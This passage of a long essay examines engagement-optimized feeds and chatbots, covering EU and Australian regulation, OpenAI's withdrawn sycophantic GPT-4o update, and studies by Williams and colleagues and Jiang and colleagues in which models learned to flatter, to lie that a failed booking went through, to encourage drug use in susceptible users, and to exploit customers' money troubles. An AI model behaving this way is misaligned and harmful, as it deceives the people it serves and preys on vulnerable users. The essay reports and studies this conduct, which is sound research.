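European regulators have looked at the recommender more directly. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission can act without proving that a particular person came to harm. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that the endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

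The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists highly personalized recommendations among the features that feed the urge to keep scrolling, and concludes that Meta disregarded information about how long minors spend on its apps at night. According to the Commission, users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those turned on by default for teenagers, and the parental controls require technical skill and effort from parents.

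The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last demand doesn't specify what the recommender should optimize for instead. Meta could keep tailoring feeds to each person but give more weight to survey answers or quality, or it could tailor them less. These changes would have different effects, though the Commission treats close personalization as part of the hazard.

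Neither set of findings is final. Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and only a later decision could lead to a fine, which could be as much as 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, the maximum would be about $11 billion if its parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for the Meta findings is "contestable" and that their purpose is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

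In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, which the Commission says risks exposing children and vulnerable people to harmful content (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). TikTok called this "fundamentally inaccurate". A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July. These inquiries address the same problem as Meta's study of body image, in which what the feed shows to people who are already struggling matters more than the total time spent.

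### Australia's ban after three months

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and it doesn't penalize children or parents. Because it applies to a whole country, it could in principle reveal the collective effects that trials on individuals miss.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of an official two-year evaluation, compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave before the ban and about three months after it began. All the changes in the table are statistically significant.

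| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agrees that kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use, among children who use it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

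Most children who had accounts before the ban still had them. Of those who kept an account, 50.2 percent said one reason was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said that it had estimated their age wrongly. Some use moved elsewhere. The share using Pinterest, which the ban didn't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and children spent more time on messaging and online games.

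A smaller study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, published in the *British Medical Journal*, had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents had used a fake account, and 9 to 29 percent had used someone else's account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

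The official evaluation found no change in children's well-being, distress, self-esteem or sleep. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them, because so few stopped using it. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points. Even if losing an account improved a child's well-being by half a standard deviation (SD), far more than the adult experiments would suggest, the average for all children would rise by only 0.05 SD. With the evaluators' strict significance threshold, a survey of this size could reliably detect only average changes of about 0.11 SD or more, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each child's answers before and after. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and its first survey ran into the summer holidays while the second took place during term.

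About 65 percent of the children said the law had not affected them, 20 percent reported a negative impact and 11.5 percent a positive one. Before the ban, 44 percent had expected a negative impact. One teenager felt less left out because "more of my friends don't have social media now", while another felt that following the rules meant missing out. Both reactions fit the finding that many American students would want to leave Instagram or TikTok only if everyone else did. The change in what children believe about their peers may matter more in the long run than the small fall in use, but publicity about the law could also have caused that change.

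The law restricts accounts rather than feeds, and children can watch some of the platforms without logging in. Watching without an account probably gives the recommender less personal history to use. The ban could therefore reduce personalization for some children more than it reduces their viewing, and the evaluation so far doesn't measure this.

Australia is now trying to enforce the law more strictly. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The law also faces two constitutional challenges, which the High Court heard in early November. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the Digital Freedom Project, a rights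 group, says the ban robs young people of their implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit raises similar objections along with privacy concerns, and argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

Other governments haven't waited for clearer results. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved to advance similar laws.

### Who noticed the harm

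A company is unlikely to notice from its engagement and retention figures that a teenager can't stop scrolling at night, because watching more and coming back the next day both look like success.

Meta measured safety separately, by how often people saw posts that broke its rules. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, learned how much this left out when his 14-year-old daughter told him about unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. He returned to the company as a consultant in 2019 and worked with a team that surveyed users about bad experiences. In the team's 2021 survey, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted advances in the past week. Many such messages break no rule that software can recognize. Béjar sent his concerns to Meta's leaders that year, then took them to the US Senate in 2023 because he thought the company had done too little.

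Company researchers found signs of harm once they stopped relying on behavioural data and surveyed users or paid them to leave. They were often ahead of outside researchers, who had no access to the feeds and mostly had to study the total time people spent. But the company gave their findings less weight than a fall in visits, and the public learned of the most important ones from a whistleblower and from lawsuits. Five years passed between the Mercury experiment and the filing that described it.

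Regulators can make the same mistake of counting what is easy to count. Social Media Today reported the Australian regulator's early figure of about 4.7 million under-16 accounts removed, deactivated or restricted. Daily Excelsior noted in *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* that many people hold several accounts, so the figure couldn't show how many children had left. The survey of children later showed that most of them had not left.

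## ChatGPT and AI companions: training on what users approve

ChatGPT users can tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each reply. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can learn what people like more directly from these ratings than a feed's operator can from their scrolling. But people can like a reply that is wrong or bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI made additional use of such ratings in training a new version of ChatGPT. That version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users even when that makes replies less accurate or harms the users' interests.

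### How approval becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a language model that can already continue a text and trains it to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI chooses and weights the signals that make up the score, which is called the reward. These signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

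Users never see most of these practice replies, so companies often train a second model to predict how people would rate them, much as YouTube predicts survey answers. Suppose someone with no savings wants to quit a job. The chatbot could write a candid reply that mentions the lack of savings, or a flattering one that praises the person's courage. Suppose also that the company first bases the reward on one main signal, then adds the predicted chance of a thumbs-up with a weight of 1.

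| | Main signal | P(thumbs-up) | Reward before | Share of replies before | Reward after | Share of replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 88% | 1.30 | 12% |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% | 1.40 | 88% |

The shares depend on how far training can move the model. Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward if the model strays from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and the two replies were equally likely to begin with, ideal training would end with the ratio

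flattering replies / candid replies = e^((flattering reward − candid reward) / β)

When β is 0.05 and the flattering reply leads by 0.10, the model writes e², or about 7.4, flattering replies for every candid one. Users in the example like flattery only somewhat more often than candour, but adding their ratings switches the model from usually writing candid replies to usually writing flattering ones.

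A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person using it. If flattery earns a higher reward in training, the chatbot can learn to flatter any user on any subject. On Facebook, publishers had to notice what the ranking favoured and change their posts to match, but training changes a chatbot's replies directly.

Chatbots also tailor their output differently from feeds. Millions of people use the same trained model, and its replies differ because each person writes something different. If the chatbot has a memory, earlier conversations also affect the reply. But the company applies the same reward to everyone, just as a feed applies largely the same ranking weights.

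### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, several times since May 2024. Another update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model also did well in most of OpenAI's tests before launch, including standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results, and it launched the model.

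Users soon found that the new version was not only complimenting them but also, in OpenAI's words, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, published on 2 May, gave the early assessment that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither explanation compares the model with an otherwise identical one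 trained without the extra ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

The decision to launch is better documented than the cause. As in Facebook's test of a feed without some of its quality terms, one version did better in short-term tests, but the company later judged it worse. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users in a trial like the model.

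OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. Letting people choose may not reduce sycophancy much. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than participants who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

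### Singling out susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

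In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rewarded the model for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them. The model had already had safety training and, in most settings, almost always behaved acceptably at first, but a few rounds of training on user feedback changed that.

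A model can be expected to learn to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users giving such ratings. The rest preferred sound advice. The background information given to the model suggested that the 2 percent were gullible or too dependent on their therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to advise the others properly. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the background information didn't suggest gullibility.

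Suppose that 98 out of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice wins 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone wins two. A model can win all 100 only by telling the two groups apart and encouraging just the two users who want it. In this example, more accurate personalization causes the harm, even though the company has set the same goal for every user.

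Harm to two people in 100 is also easy to miss. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples barely changed the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination.

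Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they designed the ratings to reward harmful replies. Their experiments therefore show what training can do if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are small and old by current standards.

Later research has tested parts of this on other models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that misaligned behaviour emerged in models that competed for the approval of simulated audiences. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, including some released in 2026, would use people's vulnerabilities against them. The study looked at chatbots that businesses put on their websites. For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers recorded which of two options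 a model recommended by itself, then told it, in instructions hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other option.

In one case, an airline customer who mentioned that money was extremely tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden instruction, but with the instruction it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

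With the hidden instruction, nine open models pushed the chosen option in 54.1 percent of replies, up from 13.9 percent without it. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to support the push. To measure how much the models targeted vulnerable people, the researchers compared matched customers who differed in one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Among the open models, the instruction raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

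The experiment shows that many newer models can recognize a vulnerability and use it. It doesn't show that training on approval taught them to exploit anyone, because they were following hidden instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the chosen option in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so the behaviour is avoidable, at least in this kind of test.

### Chatbots, loneliness and well-being

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long experiments on how chatbots affect their users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Only the differences between these groups can count as causal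 evidence.

Those differences were small. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned to either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text. These comparisons adjust for how long people talked, so they don't give the full effect of each version, because the version people got affected how long they talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2.

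The study also found that people who talked to the chatbot longest were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a lonely month may talk more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

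Later trials changed the chatbot's manner, which is closer to what training on approval affects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm and talked as if it had feelings, while the least was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which they talked to every weekday for four weeks.

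The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so an effect as large on average as that of leaving Facebook (0.06) is unlikely in either direction. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over the same month, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions.

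About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would develop this pattern. They conclude that ratings of single conversations, which companies typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run.

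Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People assigned to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others as before. They came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains part of the drop in satisfaction. The effect on satisfaction is causal, though the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Their explanation is less certain because they didn't randomly assign how understood people felt. The two chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

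The researchers chose conversation topics, such as ending a friendship, in which agreement could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. They also instructed a 2024 version of GPT-4o to be sycophantic, so the trial shows how a sycophantic chatbot affects people but not how sycophantic any current product is.

Giving a chatbot information about its user has so far made less difference than one might expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had mostly no effect. But these trials added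 facts about a person to the model's instructions rather than training the model on that person's approval, which is the kind of tailoring that went wrong in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Evidence on companion apps, where people talk to a chatbot as a friend or partner, is mostly observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with their chatbots reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The researchers accounted for earlier well-being, but they measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people whose friendships had weakened during the year may have turned to a chatbot as a result. Heavier use at the start didn't by itself predict lower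 well-being at the end.

The largest survey also leaves cause and effect unclear. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of almost 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had an AI companion, and those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. This could mean that AI friends make people lonely, that lonely people seek them out, or both. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most people with an AI companion can't be friendless. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the study, puts the sample at 15,925 and adds that digital contact more often supplemented real relationships than replaced them.

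Chatbots built for therapy have better evidence behind them than companions do. The 2026 review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds more randomized trials of therapy chatbots, and some short-term relief of symptoms. It treats dependence on companions as documented in some groups of users, but finds no estimate of the harm they cause across a population. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found only three trials on loneliness, with 190 people in total. The pooled result was compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a large harm.

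### What developers say they optimize for

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Feeds are ultimately judged by the same measure, retention. The people in the British trial who wanted their chatbot more while liking it less might well keep coming back, and they would count as satisfied on this measure.

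Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, addressed engagement in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. It also wants Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. This standard resembles theories of well-being that count only informed desires. It is harder to measure than return visits because a company would need to find out why people come back.

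Public measurements provide little evidence of whether either company meets its own standard. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. But their data cover the whole industry and end before Anthropic's constitution appeared.

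Meta has described its practice with AI characters in much more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes these conversations as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, and states that the models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main measures of success were how regularly and how much people used the characters.

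Paid annotators chose which of two replies was more engaging, and their choices provided most of the reward. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help select training examples. It tested eight versions on the public for a week each. Seven increased both measures of engagement, by up to 8.8 percent on one and 19.4 percent on the other. The researchers also tracked safety violations and how well characters followed instructions, but well-being was not among the primary measures.

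Usage fell by 2.9 percent with one version, even though the model that predicted people's preferences scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from real users. Training had produced replies that scored well with the predictor but didn't appeal to people. Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65 percent as a warning. This protects Meta against a reward that fails to predict engagement, but it doesn't test whether the engagement benefits users.

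Advertising gives companies another reason to want long conversations. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised that the ads wouldn't influence answers and repeated that it doesn't optimize for time spent. Users can't easily check such a promise. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one hidden sentence changed what most models recommended. Even detectors trained to identify exploitative sales pitches did so only 79 percent of the time when they had just the reply to go on.

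Courts may obtain better evidence than outside researchers have. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

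These are allegations of severe harm to particular people, and trials that find no average effect on a few thousand volunteers can't rule them out. Proof of such harm wouldn't show that training on approval caused it, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice for other reasons. OpenAI's records of what it rewarded in training and what its tests found would be more informative about the cause. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

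## Whether tailoring to each person avoided the failures of imposed plans

Several of the companies in these cases optimized something they could count while people lost something the companies weren't counting. James Scott found the same pattern in much earlier government plans. Feeds avoid part of the problem because they treat each person differently, whereas Scott's planners treated people as interchangeable. But the companies still judged success by largely the same measure for everyone, and tailoring made some of that measure's failures harder to see.

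### Scott's account of failed plans

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott asks why so many twentieth-century schemes, from Soviet collective farms to compulsory villages in Tanzania, hurt the people they were supposed to help. He starts with what he calls legibility. A government can't tax, conscript or assist people it knows nothing about, so officials replace tangled local customs with surnames, land maps, registers and standard measures. These record only what interests officials, but Scott thinks modern welfare and freedom depend on them.

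In his account, a full disaster requires three more conditions. Planners must believe in high modernism, an uncritical confidence that science can redesign society. The state must be willing to force the design on people, and society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war or a revolution. Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, the same confidence sometimes led to useful reforms.

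The plans failed because a working society depends on much that no plan contains. Scott's example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the official rules exactly. Most of what the rules leave out is practical knowledge gained from experience, which he calls mētis. Planners who ignored or suppressed this knowledge damaged what they were trying to run.

Scientific forestry shows how this happens even when the planners get what they measure. In late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials wanted a steady income from timber. Foresters counted the trees on sample plots, calculated how much wood a standard tree contained, and drew up tables that gave the yield of a whole forest. Then they replanted forests in straight rows to match the tables, using trees of the same age and often the same species, commonly Norway spruce. Peasants lost grazing,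 food and medicines, none of which had appeared in the tables.

Timber production did very well for the first generation of trees, which could take eighty years to grow. But it commonly fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, apparently because the first trees had been drawing on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters responded by putting up nest boxes for birds and bringing back ants and spiders, but kept planting a single species.

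Scott considers single measures invaluable to people who understand which questions can't be answered with them, and harmful when they replace all other considerations. He extends his criticism to business, writing that large companies standardize the world as much as states do, except that for them "simplification must pay".

### The cases side by side

The table compares six proxies from the earlier cases. Correction times run from when the company adopted the proxy, except for Twitter, where they run from the February 2023 audit.

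| Case | Proxy | What it missed | Who noticed | Time to correction | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2011 | Clicks | Whether viewers found what they wanted | YouTube's own team | About a year | Watch time |
| YouTube, 2012 | Watch time | Whether viewers valued the time | YouTube's own team and outside critics | Three years to demote tabloid-style videos, at least seven to add a survey measure | Watch time combined with predicted ratings and quality signals |
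| Facebook, 2018 | Points for comments, shares and reactions | Whether people were chatting or fighting | Publishers, political parties and Facebook's researchers | About two years for civic and health posts, over three for politics in general | Less weight on predicted comments and shares for those posts |
| Twitter, later X | Predicted engagement, especially replies | Whether people wanted the posts they answered | Outside researchers and X's staff | Over three years | More weight on replies to friends |
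| Instagram, teenagers | Engagement, plus a count of rule-breaking posts | Unwanted advances, and distress about body image | Company researchers who surveyed users | Unfinished | Time limits and parental controls, and an age limit in Australia |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Thumbs-up ratings, added to other signals | Whether agreeable replies were good for people | Expert testers, then users | Less than a week | The previous version, with a promise to test for sycophancy |

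YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time served both the company and many of its viewers. Clicks had been a bad proxy for what either wanted, so the company had good reason to replace them.

Facebook's stated goal in 2018 was its users' well-being, but it measured something else. This is also the case closest to high modernism. The company took a general theory that conversation is a better use of social media than scrolling, turned it into a point scale in little more than a month, and applied the scale across countries and cultures. The theory was partly true, but the scale also gave points for quarrels.

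OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, apparently largely because the fault was easy to see. A flattering reply appears in full on the user's screen, and many users were getting similar replies that they could compare. A feed's mistakes are spread over millions of different screens, and users cannot see the posts that the ranking left out. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore. If the model had misled only a few susceptible people, as a model did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, it might have stayed in use much longer.

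Some corrections were slow because of money, as when Zuckerberg refused to accept a large drop in the comment score. But Facebook also took three years to stop counting angry reactions, even though that change did not reduce activity.

Several of the repairs resemble the foresters' nest boxes because they left the underlying system in place. Facebook and Instagram added time reminders and demoted some harmful posts, but kept ranking mainly by predicted engagement.

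### How feeds differ from Scott's plans

Scott's planners worked for what he calls abstract citizens, who needed a certain amount of housing, water and transport but had no tastes, history or opinions. A feed is built around each person's tastes and history. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) acknowledge this difference in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, which compares the bureaucracies Scott studied with "high-tech modernism", their name for using machine learning to organize social, economic and political life.

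They write that machine learning discards much less information than a bureaucracy and can sort people into much narrower categories. Netflix places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities", and someone with unusual habits could in principle cause the system to form a new one. The Netflix studies found that this finer detail makes a real difference to what people watch.

Feeds also adapt quickly. Scott advises planners to take small steps and prefer changes they can undo, and technology companies routinely do both. A forester might wait most of a lifetime to learn whether a planting scheme worked, while a company can try a new ranking on a small share of users for two weeks and then drop it. Short tests can mislead, as Facebook's experiment with quality terms showed, but a company that runs a longer test can still undo the change.

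Most feeds don't prescribe a way of life. A person who cares only about chess and gardening can have a feed full of both without any official's approval. High modernists believed they knew better than the people they planned for, whereas platform companies, as Farrell and Fourcade describe them, claim to reflect what the crowd wants.

Finally, no state forces anyone to use Instagram, and users can leave or turn to newspapers, courts and legislatures for help. Scott considers all four of his conditions necessary for a full disaster, so his theory predicts that feeds will do much less damage than collectivization did. The small average effects in the deactivation experiments fit that prediction, though they don't rule out serious harm to a few people.

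### What the records leave out

Feeds use detailed information, but most of it covers what people did inside an app, and little of it covers why. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), which borrows Scott's idea of legibility, points out that a record of what someone listens to doesn't show whether the music accompanies work or a gathering of friends. More data may not solve this. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, argues that finding patterns in data is much easier than working out what they mean, because their meaning depends on the situation in which people produced the data.

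Greene and Shmueli (2019), in *How Personal is Machine Learning Personalization?*, doubt that the results are as personal as they seem, because the predictions draw on the behaviour of similar users. Engineers define "similar" by whatever makes the predictions most accurate, whether or not those users share any values or sense of identity.

Accurate predictions can also make software seem to understand someone better than it does. Greene and Shmueli discuss an experiment in which a simple recommender predicted people's ratings of jokes better than their friends and spouses did. But the researchers had already solved a much harder problem by choosing, from all the jokes in the world, 12 that suited the participants' language and country.

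In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), Farrell writes that it is an open question whether machine learning can capture the practical knowledge that Scott valued. A large language model isn't a set of rules like those that planners wrote, so Scott's criticism of rules may not apply to it directly. In the MovieLens study, people's own guesses about films improved the models' predictions, which suggests that behavioural records still leave something out.

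Companies can redesign an app to record more of users' reactions. Wei argues in *Seeing Like an Algorithm* (2020) that TikTok's recommendations work well partly because the app shows one video at a time, so every swipe or replay is a reaction to that video. When several posts appear on screen together, it is hard to infer which one bored the reader, and someone who strongly disagrees with a colleague's post but decides not to reply leaves no record of it. Wei thinks such mild displeasure slowly drives people away, and advises designers to "first serve the algorithm" in order to serve users.

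The Prussian foresters likewise rearranged the forest to make it easier to measure. The peasants got nothing from that, whereas TikTok's users may well get better videos from TikTok's arrangement. But TikTok still learns only how someone reacts to a video at the time, not whether they are later glad to have spent an hour watching.

People also change what they post to get more engagement. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that its ranking had pushed them towards divisive posts, and Narayanan mentions that American politicians became less civil because incivility got more attention. Each user's feed is chosen for that user, but from posts written to earn the same rewards, so more accurate matching can't supply the posts that people stopped writing.

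### One measure of success

The company decides what counts as a good result. Greene and Shmueli note that on Instagram's Explore page in 2019, engineers set the weights on predicted actions based on their own assumptions about what users intended. Meta varies how much some predictions count from person to person, but a user can't tell Facebook to count an evening as a success if they read one good article and went to bed early.

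Docherty and Biega argue that no measure of engagement can represent everyone's well-being, because ideas of a good life differ between cultures and people's circumstances affect how well they can live. Ten minutes of messaging may be essential contact for someone living far from family but a distraction for someone whose family is in the next room. Predicting more accurately who will send messages doesn't distinguish between these cases.

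An organization can harm people without any vision of how they should live. The Prussian officials who practiced scientific forestry wanted timber revenue and didn't need a theory of how peasants ought to live, but the peasants lost things the officials didn't count in their revenue figures. Engineers could reply that engagement isn't a theory of the good life, so nobody is imposing one. This distinguishes feeds from collective farms and planned cities, but not from scientific forestry.

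### Why users find it hard to object or leave

People who know they are in a category can accept it, argue about its boundaries, or organize against it. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning replaces this open exchange with one that people can't see. The software assigns people to groups, records their reactions and reassigns them, usually without their knowledge. Many of the groups have no name that a member would recognize.

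Their example is American credit. Banks once refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone could see the pattern on a map. After the law banned this, lenders moved to individual scores, and later to machine learning that can use signals as faint as a phone's average battery level. Racial disparities persisted but became harder to see or to act against together. The example shows how more precise treatment can weaken a group's ability to complain. It doesn't show that lending got worse overall, since individual scoring may still be fairer than refusing everyone on a street.

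Farrell and Fourcade write that bespoke categories make it "harder for people to identify their common fate", and feeds have a similar effect. Residents of a badly planned city share its streets, but two people whose feeds have both become angrier may each assume that the other sees something quite different. In most of the table's cases, the fault became clear only after someone collected evidence from many people, which individual users can't easily do. Platforms offer controls, but few people use them, and a control over topics doesn't change the goal of the ranking.

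Users can leave a feed in a few taps, but what they lose by leaving depends on what other people do. In the campus experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average student who used TikTok wanted to be paid to quit while others stayed, but would have paid to have everyone quit. The researchers conclude that many people feel compelled to use a product they wish didn't exist. Social pressure is far milder than the force behind Scott's worst cases, but it still makes the number of people who stay a poor measure of how many are content.

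### Disputes over high-tech modernism

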